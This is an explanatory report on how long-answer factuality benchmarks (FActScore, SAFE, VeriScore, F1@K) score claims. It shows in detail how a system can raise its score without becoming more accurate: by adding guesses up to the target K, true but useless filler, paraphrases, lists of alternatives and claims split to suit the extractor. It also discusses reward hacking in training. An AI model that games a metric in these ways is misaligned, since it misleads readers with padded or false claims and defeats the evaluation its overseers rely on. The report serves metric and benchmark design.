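# How factuality scores for long answers can be gamed by aiming at a set length or number of facts

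## How a long answer is turned into a factuality score

Long-form factuality is the accuracy of answers that run to a paragraph or more, which large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often write. Most such answers contain both true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40 per cent of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. Marking each answer, or even each sentence, as right or wrong would hide most of this variation.

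Benchmarks score a long answer by its claims, which are short statements taken out of the answer so that each can be checked alone. A program splits the answer into claims, looks up evidence for each, labels each supported or unsupported, and computes a score from the counts. FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024) set this pattern, and researchers still measure new methods against them. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes SAFE and VeriScore among its baselines. *EAVer* (2026), which groups related claims and keeps evidence for reuse, treats all three as fixed pipelines to improve on.

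### One sentence, eight claims

In an example from Min and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of the television performer Ylona Garcia wrote a sentence saying she had appeared in various shows and naming three of them. That sentence breaks down into eight claims, paraphrased here with the labels that human annotators chose after consulting Wikipedia.

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in several TV shows | supported |
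| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | supported |
| The title *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents* is a TV show | irrelevant |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | irrelevant |

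The two irrelevant claims only elaborate on appearances that Wikipedia does not confirm. In the totals that Min and colleagues publish, irrelevant claims add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so this sentence scores four out of eight. Every claim has the same weight, which Min and colleagues list as an assumption of their method. For example, the claim that *ASAP* is a television show counts as much as the claim that Garcia was on it.

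A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims with this label that ChatGPT had made about little-known people, and found support outside Wikipedia for three of them.

Human labelling of this kind cost about $4 per answer, so software usually does the later steps. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the automatic version of FActScore works. Simple text processing first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then lists the claims in each sentence, guided by a few worked examples that resemble that sentence. For each claim, a search tool fetches the five most relevant passages from Wikipedia. A second language model receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and the program labels the claim with whichever of the two words appears first in the reply. There is no third label for irrelevant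 claims.

For each of three systems, the best automatic variant came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score. But the best variant differed between systems, and a variant can come close to the human score while misjudging many individual claims, because those errors can cancel out.

### How the three tools pick out claims

FActScore extracts every claim from each sentence separately, without using the surrounding text, so a claim may begin with "his" or "she" and never name the person. This does little harm in biographies, because FActScore checks the claims only against that person's Wikipedia page.

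*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Jerry Wei and colleagues, introduces SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE uses nearly the same extraction prompt as FActScore but checks claims with Google Search. Because an unexplained pronoun would make a search query unclear, SAFE adds a step that rewrites each claim to stand on its own. It also adds a step that drops claims it judges irrelevant to the question.

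VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines these as descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. Opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories do not qualify. In the extraction prompt's worked examples, a sentence about sweet potato roots produces five claims, including that they are large and that they are starchy, while an anecdote about relatives who ate the wedding-cake samples produces none. The extracting model receives the question and up to three sentences before and one after the current sentence, so it can fill in names during extraction and needs no separate rewriting step.

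Three raters compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison favoured VeriScore because the raters had to look for lists with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check. It still shows that the choice of extractor changes which claims are counted. Extraction also has weaknesses that matter later in this report, when we discuss claims that are true but useless.

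VeriScore then sends each claim to Google as a query and gives a language model the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported if the results back every part of it and contradict none. Song and colleagues first had people judge 320 claims this way. They found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. Because so few claims were contradicted, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, which therefore consists mostly of claims for which the search found too little evidence.

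To test VeriScore's labels, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore gave the same label 84 per cent of the time. The annotators confirmed 97 per cent of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65 per cent of its rejections, so its precision figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

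The procedure is also slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that the average answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims. Scoring it takes 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, or about 100 seconds. To speed this up, they trained a single model to extract and check all the claims in one pass.

### Precision, and the missing list

If an answer contains T claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/T. FActScore reports only precision, averaged over the prompts that a model answers.

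An answer can score high on precision by saying little. A one-line biography that gives only a correct birthplace scores 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also describe an accurate biography of Mary I of England that recounts how she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen. They recommend publishing the average number of claims and the refusal rate next to the score. In their study, GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims, while those of the open model Alpaca 65B averaged 17.

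Precision is usually paired with recall, the share of expected items that are present. Recall is simple to measure in a search for known items, because somebody has the full list. For an open question, nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, and two historians who tried to do so for Mary I would produce different lists. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls defining the complete set infeasible for open-domain text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) approximates it with a list of facts drawn from documents retrieved for each question, but the score then depends on the quality of the list.

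SAFE took a different way out, replacing the list with a number. The target K is the number of supported claims at which an answer receives full recall, and it stands for how many facts a user wants. Which facts they are does not matter. VeriScore adopted the same measure:

- Precision: P = S/T
- Recall at K: R = S/K, capped at 1
- F1@K: 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if the answer has no supported claims

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, which stays close to the smaller of the two. The one-line biography therefore scores low despite its perfect precision, because its recall is near zero.

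An answer with 40 claims (T), 30 of them supported (S), has a precision of 30/40, or 0.75. With a target of 64 (K), its recall at K is 30/64, or 0.469, and its F1@K is 0.577. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(K + T), here 60/104. Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and only precision affects the score. An answer with 66 supported claims out of 88 therefore scores 0.857, the same as one with 96 out of 128, because both have a precision of 0.75.

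Song and colleagues describe S as the number of supported claims, but their equation for it mistakenly divides by the number of claims. Taken literally, it would divide by 40 twice when calculating precision in the example, giving about 0.019. *FactCorrector* (2026) correctly prints S as a plain count. Rajendhran and colleagues include all claims in the recall term, supported or not, so false claims count towards recall as much as true ones. The example answer would then have a recall of 40/64 and an F1@K of 0.682. Scores from this formula are not comparable with scores from Song and colleagues' formula, even when both are called F1@K.

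Recall at K is true recall in only one situation, a task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) where the prompt supplies a list of claims and the answer must include exactly those. K is then the length of the list. In all other cases, someone has to choose K as a stand-in for the number of claims the answer should include.

### Where K comes from, and how a leaderboard figure arises

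K is usually set to a median. Song and colleagues counted the claims in each answer from all the models they were comparing, then took the median for each type of question. The medians were 32 for LongFact, a set of questions about objects and concepts; 26 for biographies; 21 for lay explanations from the forum ELI5; 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations; and 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need a short reply. Other researchers fix K in advance. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 throughout its long-answer test.

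The median counts all claims, but recall at K counts only supported ones, so an answer of exactly median length falls short of full recall unless every claim in it is supported. Its F1@K equals its precision, because 2S/(K + T) reduces to S/T when T = K. Longer answers can score above their precision and shorter ones below it.

Setting K to a median also makes a model's score depend on the other models in the comparison, so the same answers can receive a different score when those models change. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the raw number of supported claims alongside precision.

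Once K is set, the benchmark computes F1@K for each answer and averages the scores over all questions of the same type. Song and colleagues did this for 16 models, with 50 questions in each of six domains, then averaged the domain scores. GPT-4o scored highest in their 2024 table, at 66.5 out of 100, and the best open-weight model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 58.5.

Because the benchmark averages the F1 scores of individual answers, a model's reported score can be lower than the F1 calculated from its average precision and recall. In the results of Bang and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku has an average precision of 65.2 and an average recall of 59.0. The harmonic mean of those figures is 61.9, but the table gives an F1@32 of 58.5. The average of the individual scores can never exceed the F1 of the averages, and it is lower when some answers have high precision but low recall and others have the reverse.

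A scoring method also needs a rule for answers that contain no claims. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, while F1@K, as Song and colleagues define it, gives zero to an answer with no supported claims. The choice of rule can change a score greatly. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained with a method called FAITH. Most of the model's replies to general instructions contained no checkable claims. Its average precision was 0.101 when those replies counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out.

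The recall term can also reverse a ranking based on precision alone. On the FreshQA questions, 74.7 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were supported, against 72.7 per cent of Claude 3 Haiku's. Haiku still had the higher F1@K, partly because it averaged 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o averaged 3.4, below the target of 4. Song and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o's were short and to the point, while Haiku's gave more auxiliary information. They concluded that a fair comparison has to account for length, but doubted that forcing all models to write equally long answers was the right way to do this, since people don't use the models that way.

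Developers also use scores like this as rewards in training, which can lead to reward hacking, where a system raises its score without improving what the score should measure. For instance, a model could learn to add filler claims that do not help answer the question, because each one that the checker finds supported adds to S.

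## The case for a fixed target number of facts

The argument for F1@K starts from the faults of two simpler scores, precision alone and a count of supported claims. Either score can rank a bad answer first, as three hypothetical answers show.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| A careful page | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
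| A sprawling essay | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The single sentence scores highest on precision, and the essay scores highest on the count, even though 160 of its claims failed the check. F1@32 gives the highest score to the careful page, which most readers would choose.

### What precision and counts reward

Precision scores favour shorter answers even among those of ordinary length, because accuracy tends to fall as answers grow. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that the precision of model-written biographies fell from 94.5 per cent at 100 words to 92.2 at 200 and 90.5 at about 500. For long descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent between 100 and 500 words. Min and colleagues had already found that later claims within a single answer were wrong more often. They suggest that models tend to begin with widely repeated facts,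 such as a person's nationality, and that early errors lead to further ones.

These drops are small, but when precision is the only measure, any drop makes the 100-word biography score higher. The same problem affects rankings of models. In the results that Min and colleagues published with their software, Alpaca 65B has a precision of 55.6 per cent and OpenAI's InstructGPT 52.8. But InstructGPT wrote 27.7 claims per biography and Alpaca 17.1, so InstructGPT gave about 15 supported claims per biography and Alpaca between 9 and 10. With a target of 26, which Song and colleagues use for biographies, these averages give a rough F1 of 0.54 for InstructGPT and 0.44 for Alpaca.

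A count has the opposite fault, since one more true claim always raises it. Taking the logarithm slows the growth without stopping it. Amatya and colleagues describe a training method called FactGRPO whose reward formula includes a weighted log(1 + S) term. Under that term, going from 60 supported claims to 120 earns about as much as going from 30 to 60. (The released configuration sets the weight to zero.)

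The cap in F1@K stops this growth. The score also stays between 0 and 1, so a few very long answers cannot dominate an average over many questions. Choosing one number for each type of question takes far less work than writing a list of expected facts for every question.

### K as a description of the reader

Defenders of F1@K can interpret K as the number of facts someone wants, with each fact up to K worth the same and any further facts worth nothing extra. Older evaluations used similar ideas, such as the length allowance that TREC gave each answer when evaluating question-answering systems. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines K as the "expected number of correct claims" for a domain, and calls precision "factuality" and recall at K "helpfulness".

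Suppose one system gives 20 claims per answer, 19 of them supported, and another gives 60, of which 48 are supported. With a target of 10 facts, the short answer scores 0.97 and the long one 0.89. With a target of 64, the short answer scores 0.45 and the long one 0.77. The long answer scores higher once the target exceeds about 23. If the target K is the number of facts a reader wants, this reversal is reasonable, because no single ranking could serve both a reader who wants 10 facts and one who wants 64.

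The results of Luo and colleagues give some support to the name "helpfulness". Their baselines include models trained to decline when they are likely to be wrong. This training cut average F1 across five benchmarks from 60.6 to 37.9 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 61.5 to 24.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. FActScore would not have penalized the refusals.

### An earlier device: FActScore's penalty for short answers

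Min and colleagues had already built a cruder protection against very short answers. They left recall to future work, but the software they released with their paper multiplies an answer's precision by a penalty if the answer has too few claims.

The penalty depends on the number of claims, T, and a threshold called gamma, which is 10 by default. In the copy of the code on uithub, the rule is:

- T above gamma: multiply precision by 1
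- T at or below gamma: multiply precision by exp(1 − gamma/T)

*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the second line as exp((1 − gamma)/T) instead. Under that formula, a perfect ten-claim answer would score 0.41 and a perfect eleven-claim answer would score 1. The code has no such jump, because its penalty reaches 1 at exactly ten claims. The next table compares the code's rule with F1@10 for answers in which every claim is supported.

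| Claims, all supported | Precision with FActScore's penalty | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty is much harsher on very short answers, but in the documentation, Min and colleagues say they don't expect it to change rankings unless a system consistently writes overly short answers. Users can also switch it off by setting gamma to 0. The documentation equates ten claims with roughly two sentences, so gamma is a minimum for an answer to count as long-form, while a K of 32 or 64 describes a full-sized answer.

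FActScore's penalty also depends on all claims, including false ones, while F1@K counts only supported claims towards the target, so false claims don't help an answer reach it. Under FActScore, an answer with five true claims scores 0.37, and adding five false claims raises the score to 0.50 because the gain from removing the penalty exceeds the loss of precision. Under F1@10, the same addition lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.50.

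### When the prompt supplies the facts

A fixed target is clearly right when the user has said which facts to include. In the task from *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, the prompt contains a list of claims and an instruction, such as to write a short biography of the novelist Elena Ferrante, and K is the number of claims in the list.

VeriScore's extractor lists the claims in an answer, and a language model judges whether each one means the same as a claim supplied in the prompt. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that match supplied ones, and recall is the share of supplied claims that the answer covers. Because the scoring uses the supplied claims instead of outside evidence, a model can do well by repeating them even when they are false. One task, for example, asks for a biography of Oscar Wilde as the scientist who discovered quantum mechanics.

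The benchmark has six tasks of this kind, and the right target differs widely between them. The average prompt supplies 50.5 claims in one set of biographies, about 20 in another, and 12.5 in the set of lay explanations. Even with a known target, no tested model included exactly the right claims in more than 30 per cent of its answers. Extra training raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.1 to 91.0.

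Counting is legitimate here partly because the supplied claims must be relevant to the instruction and free of duplicates and contradictions. Recall also depends on which claims the answer covers, so repeating one point ten times earns credit for only one claim. An open question offers none of these guarantees. In the benchmark's two "partial" tasks, such as summarising a news article, the model may choose a relevant subset of the supplied claims. No set number is then correct, and the benchmark drops recall and scores only precision.

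### How widely researchers use F1@K

Most uses of F1@K since 2024 are on open questions, where K is an estimate. Besides HalluLens, described in the previous section, several papers that propose new training methods report F1@K as a main result. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports recall at K and F1@K alongside precision on long-answer benchmarks. It argues that rewards based only on precision make models conservative, but it trains on a checklist of verified facts and uses F1@K only for evaluation.

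Luo and colleagues use F1@K as their primary measure on all five benchmarks. They train a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. Their full method raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B from 60.6 to 66.1. Amatya and colleagues also reported F1@K in their October 2026 comparison of five training methods, with targets of 20 facts for biographies and 19 for general factual requests.

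Researchers also train models on the score. Amatya and colleagues describe FactAlign, a 2024 method that uses SAFE to score a model's answers at a target of 100 facts. It labels an answer desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's own average, then trains the model towards the desirable answers. A target of 100 is high, given that GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims in Min and colleagues' study. Few answers would reach 100 supported claims, so adding one more would nearly always raise the score.

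One of Luo and colleagues' baselines is reinforcement learning with VeriScore as a continuous reward. It raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5 to 68.0 but lowered that of Qwen3-4B from 60.6 to 59.9.

### Answers to the charge that K is arbitrary

One answer is to set K separately for each kind of task, as Song and colleagues do with their medians, so that a reply to a question that needs four facts isn't expected to contain 32. The median looks sensible for biographies, at least. The human-written biographies in Min and colleagues' comparison averaged 29 claims, close to the target of 26 that Song and colleagues derived from model answers, although FActScore and VeriScore split text differently.

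Amatya and colleagues took their targets from an earlier pool of answers and kept them fixed, so a model's score does not change when another model joins the comparison. But the targets are medians of model answers, so they measure how much models write rather than how much readers want. A median taken from wordier models would be higher even if readers didn't want longer answers.

Another option is to report scores at several values of K. The paper that introduced SAFE reports them at 64 and 178. A system that leads at both suits readers who want a moderate number of facts as well as those who want many. If the ranking changes, readers can use the score whose target is closer to the number of facts they want. Reporting more scores takes almost no extra work, because extracting and checking claims is the slow part and neither step depends on K. Anyone who has the counts for each answer can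 compute the score for any target. The drawback is that a leaderboard with several scores may not have a single winner, and a developer who trains on the score still has to choose a target or a way of combining several.

### What the case assumes

Even with a separate K for each task, the same number has to suit every question within the task. This is a strong assumption for biographies, because Min and colleagues deliberately chose people ranging from very famous to very obscure. Suppose only ten facts about an obscure person are on record. A biography that states all ten and nothing else is as complete as it can be, yet with a target of 26 its recall is 10/26 and its F1 is 0.56. A biography of a famous politician can reach full recall with 26 facts while leaving out most of what matters.

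The case also assumes that every supported claim is worth the same, but how much a claim adds depends partly on how the extractor splits a sentence. One worked example in FActScore's extraction prompt says that NASA selected the astronaut Michael Collins in its third group in 1963 and that he was a back-up pilot for Gemini 7. Min and colleagues list eight claims for this sentence. Five of them state, in increasing detail, that he became an astronaut, and each would count separately towards K.

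Recall also doesn't depend on how important each fact is. The biography of Mary I that omits how she regained her place in the succession could make up the lost recall with any other true claim about her, even one about a favourite dress.

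## How a system can be tuned to the target without becoming more accurate

A developer who knows how a benchmark computes its score can tune a system to the formula. Training on the score can produce the same adjustments without anyone planning them. With F1@K, the number of claims per answer is the easiest thing to adjust. Three hypothetical systems show this for a target K of 64.

| System | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 |
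|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.731 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.889 |
| C | 64 | 64 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

System C's answers contain 30 facts that help the reader and 34 filler claims, all of them true. With only the 30 useful facts, C would score 0.638 and rank last.

B scores higher than A even though one in five of its claims fails the check, compared with one in twenty of A's. A reader who wants 64 facts may well prefer B. But A's developers could raise its score without making it more accurate. Correcting both of A's errors would bring its score to 80/104, or 0.769, while leaving them in and having A add 18 guesses, half of them right, would bring it to 0.770. With 52 such guesses, A would reach the target of 64 correct facts and score 0.821, but each answer would contain 28 errors instead of 2.

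### When one more claim raises the score

The size of this incentive follows from the formula. The derivation shows what the score favours, but it isn't experimental evidence of what any existing system does.

As long as S is below K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K). Suppose a system adds one claim that has a chance p of passing the check. T rises by one for certain and S rises by p on average, so the expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(T + 1 + K). This is higher than before whenever

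p > S/(T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current score. For A it is 38/104, so adding any guess with a better than 37 per cent chance of passing raises A's expected score. On a scale of 100, a claim that passes adds 1.2 points and a claim that fails subtracts 0.7. Because half the score can never exceed 0.5, adding a claim that is more likely to pass than to fail always raises the expected score while the answer is below the target.

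Once S reaches K, the score depends only on precision and becomes 2S/(S + T). Adding another claim then raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of passing exceeds, roughly, the precision of the answer so far. For B, which has just reached the target, this threshold rises from 0.44 to 0.80. A failed claim costs B about 0.6 points on either side of the target, but the gain from a claim that passes drops from 0.8 points to 0.15.

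The best policy is therefore to guess freely until K claims are supported and then stop guessing. In practice the switch is more gradual, because a system cannot predict exactly how many of its claims will pass. If each of B's 80 claims had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing, the number that passed would typically vary by three or four either way.

If guesses raise the score at first, more guesses with the same chance p of being supported will keep raising it. Adding them moves the threshold, S/(T + K), towards p but never beyond it, so p stays above the threshold. If A's guesses had only a 40 per cent chance, it would need 65 of them to gain the missing 26 supported claims. Its score would still rise from 0.731 to 0.757, while its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.61.

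### The same rule in ordinary F1

Researchers already knew this threshold from work on classifiers, programs that decide which items belong to a category. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) assumed that a classifier gives each item a well-calibrated probability of belonging, meaning that about 30 per cent of the items given a probability of 30 per cent do belong. They proved that such a classifier achieves its best F1 by accepting every item whose probability is at least half of that best F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same threshold by setting the derivative of F1 to zero, and credits Lipton and colleagues with the result.

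The theorem also applies to F1@K because, below the target, F1@K is ordinary F1 with K in place of the number of items to be found. Ordinary F1 is twice the number of correct finds, divided by the number of items accepted plus the number that should have been found. F1@K has no list of items to find, so any claim that passes the check earns credit, whereas in a real search a guess must match one of the items sought.

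The theorem refers to the best attainable score, while the derivation above starts from the current one. An answer with a single supported claim has a threshold of 1/65, so a guess with a 2 per cent chance of being supported would pass, but it doesn't necessarily belong in the best possible answer. A system that ranks its claims by confidence would add the better ones first, and each would raise the threshold. It should stop when the next claim's chance of being supported falls below half the score it has reached, or when it reaches the target.

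Whether a claim is worth including therefore depends on the rest of the answer. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier should accept an item with a probability of 0.1 if all the other items are less likely, but not in a large batch where every other item has a probability of 0.5, because the threshold there is about one third. For long answers, weaker systems can therefore raise their scores by including claims that are less likely to pass. A system whose best attainable score is 0.4 should include claims with as little as a 20 per cent chance of passing, while one that can reach 0.9 should leave out claims below 45 per cent.

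Lipton and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a classifier that cannot tell items apart maximises its expected F1 by accepting all of them. Similarly, a system that cannot tell its good claims from its bad ones would gain by making more claims. If one in five of its claims passed, then at a target of 64 it would score about 0.13 with 30 claims per answer and about 0.33 with 320, at a precision of 0.2 in both cases. Something other than the score has to stop such a system from adding claims. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, for example, a limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per answer would have cut it off well before 320 claims.

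Lipton and colleagues also saw the effect in a working system. They built a program that tagged biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, and chose a threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 score across terms. For common terms the thresholds were sensible, such as 0.458 for "Humans". For some rare terms the program had almost no information, and the thresholds fell nearly to zero. The program applied several of these terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

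### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats each claim separately, assuming that a wrong guess doesn't make later claims less accurate. If one error led to more, guessing would lower the score more than the formula suggests. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested this on biographies written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers made the first sentence false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. In the later sentences, 91.2 per cent of claims were supported, compared with 90.8 per cent when the first sentence was left unchanged. A separate analysis found that a claim directly after an error was slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect then disappeared. Treating claims separately is therefore a fair approximation, at least for this model and task.

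The chance p is also the chance that the checker accepts a claim, which can differ from the chance that the claim is true. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims and found that the accepted ones read like an encyclopedia, while the rejected ones often drew a connection that no search result stated. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. A system tuned to the score would therefore do better by replacing even correct explanations with isolated facts.

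Finally, the optimal policy requires a system to predict, to some extent, which claims will pass. Luo and colleagues train models to label their own reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable. They set the training labels by applying a cut-off to the share of a step's claims that pass VeriScore. A developer interested only in F1@K could lower the cut-off for a short answer until the answer reached the target.

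### Writing or training for a set number of claims

The simplest way to reach a target is to ask for the right length. In Song and colleagues' data, GPT-4's answers to LongFact questions contain 2.24 verifiable claims per sentence, and K for these questions is 32. At a precision of 90 per cent, a system needs about 36 claims, or 16 sentences, to reach the target. A developer can ask for 16 sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each question.

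Such an instruction can change the score a great deal without changing what the model knows. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* added a line to the system prompt asking for a certain number of words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, the fall in precision reported earlier means that about 89.5 per cent of the claims in the extra 400 words passed when the biography grew from 100 words to 500. That is far above any threshold that applies below the target, but slightly below the precision of the whole answer, so the best length for this model is the one that just reaches K. Assuming 12 claims per 100 words and a target of 64, the 100-word biography would score about 0.30 and the 500-word one about 0.88.

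In Song and colleagues' comparison of models, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 out of 100, while the November 2023 version averaged 8.6 sentences and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the later version's low score to its shorter answers, which lowered recall.

Training can build the preferred length into the model. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which describes the method mentioned earlier that uses a target of 100, counts an answer as desirable only if its F1@100 is above 0.75. This cut-off split the answers roughly in half, and Amatya and colleagues describe it as the model's own average. No answer with 60 claims or fewer can be desirable, however accurate it is, because even 60 claims that are all supported score exactly 0.75. An answer with 160 claims, 60 of them unsupported, scores 0.769 and passes.

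Huang and Chen's main result is that F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5 for Gemma 2B, a small open model. The average number of claims doubled, from 66.8 to 135.1, and precision rose from 77.4 to 79.6 per cent. Calculating roughly from these averages, the extra claims alone would have raised the score to about 87, and the better precision alone to about 64. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from making more claims, and Huang and Chen say that the method mainly increases output while maintaining precision. That is useful to someone who wants 100 facts. The test questions asked for as many details and examples as possible, but few ordinary questions do.

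### Guessing by listing alternatives

A system can also turn one unknown fact into several claims, one of which is bound to be true. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that describes a coin as landing both heads and tails. The description is false, but a checker that checks each half separately will accept one of them.

Under F1@K, a system with a lower score can gain by listing more alternatives. If A doesn't know which of two universities someone attended, naming both adds one supported claim and one unsupported claim, and its score rises from 0.731 to 0.736. If there are three possible universities, naming them all lowers its score from 0.731 to 0.729, because each has only a one-in-three chance of being right and A's threshold is 37 per cent. A system with a score of 0.4 could gain by naming four. A reader couldn't tell from any of these lists which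 university the person attended, and saying that the person took a first degree at two of them would be wrong.

### Filler

True but useless filler avoids the errors that guessing adds. If A used it to supply the 26 supported claims it was missing, it would score 0.985, compared with 0.821 when it used guesses that were right half the time.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a hypothetical model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. If the article yields at least K claims and all of them pass the fact check, the model gets an F1@K of 1.0 on the whole benchmark without answering any of the questions. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version of the model trained for the paper called him an immigration attorney and then gave facts about immigration law, which is a milder form of the same problem.

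Even after recall reaches its cap, filler can raise the score of any answer that contains errors. An added claim helps if its chance of passing exceeds the answer's precision, and a safe general statement nearly always meets that condition. If B added 40 true filler claims to its 80, its precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.87 and its score from 0.889 to 0.929, but all 16 errors would remain.

A system needs no knowledge of the subject to produce filler. Jiang and colleagues list statements that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. They report that models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80 per cent precision under FActScore and similar measures. A fixed list of such statements, reused for every name, could fill much of a biography target if the extractor kept them and the checker accepted them.

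### Repeating and paraphrasing

Jiang and colleagues note that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by saying ten times that he is human. When the score includes recall at K, this repetition also raises recall, because each copy that the scorer counts brings the answer closer to the target of K facts.

Paraphrases are harder to catch than exact copies, which software can easily delete. Jiang and colleagues asked a version of ChatGPT to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words. It wrote that he was a professional football player, part of a football squad, and a player in a football league. All three statements are true, but the second and third add almost nothing to the first.

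Near-copies also appear without such a prompt. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues examined, VeriScore counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as separate supported claims about the same woman.

### Splitting one fact into several

An extractor can also turn one fact into several nested claims, as in the earlier example about the astronaut Michael Collins. Song and colleagues found that SAFE drew four from a description of Longwood House:

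- It is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

Sixteen sentences like this would meet a target of 64.

A system can't control the extractor, but it can write sentences that the extractor will split into many claims, such as lists and descriptions with several modifiers. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore had counted bare song titles in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith as supported claims. Splitting also multiplies errors, so a system gains most by stating the facts it is sure of in detail and the doubtful ones briefly.

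*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compares several claim extractors on the same set of biographies and finds that both the number of claims and the FActScore vary with the extractor. With one extractor, only 86 per cent of the claims followed from the original sentence; the splitting introduced the rest. A writing style tuned to one extractor may therefore score lower with another, so benchmark designers can check for this kind of tuning by rescoring the same answers with a different extractor.

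### One target for every question

All of these routes become more attractive when the target doesn't fit the question. The previous section's biography of an obscure person contains all ten facts on record but scores only 0.56 at a target of 26. Adding another claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 10/36 (about 28 per cent) chance of being right. Adding 32 guesses, half of them right, would bring the biography to the target of 26 correct claims and raise its score to 0.76, but it would also add 16 false statements about a real person. The right guesses would have to be general statements or restatements, since no other facts about the person are on record. Adding 16 true filler claims instead would give a perfect score.

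For a famous politician, the incentive is reversed. A biography with 26 claims, all supported, already scores 1.0. The system may know hundreds more facts, but adding one cannot raise the score. The score drops to 0.98 if the fact fails the check and stays at 1.0 if it passes. The system therefore has no reason to go beyond 26 easy facts, such as the politician's birthplace, schools and offices held.

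*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* gives an example of a longer answer introducing an error about a little-known person. When asked for 100 words on the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2010. When asked for 200 words, it gave the year as 2009, which the paper marks as incorrect, and added that his fairness had earned him the respect of his peers. The paper attributes such errors to a model using its most reliable knowledge first and turning to less certain material as that runs out.

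To test this, the researchers compared 400-word biographies about one part of a person's life with 400-word biographies divided between two parts. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. For early life and personal life, precision was 82.5 per cent when each text covered one topic and 85.4 per cent when it covered both. Both figures are far above 50 per cent, the level above which adding a claim always raises the expected score of an answer that is still below the target. A model that has nearly run out of reliable facts on a topic can therefore still raise its score by writing more about it.

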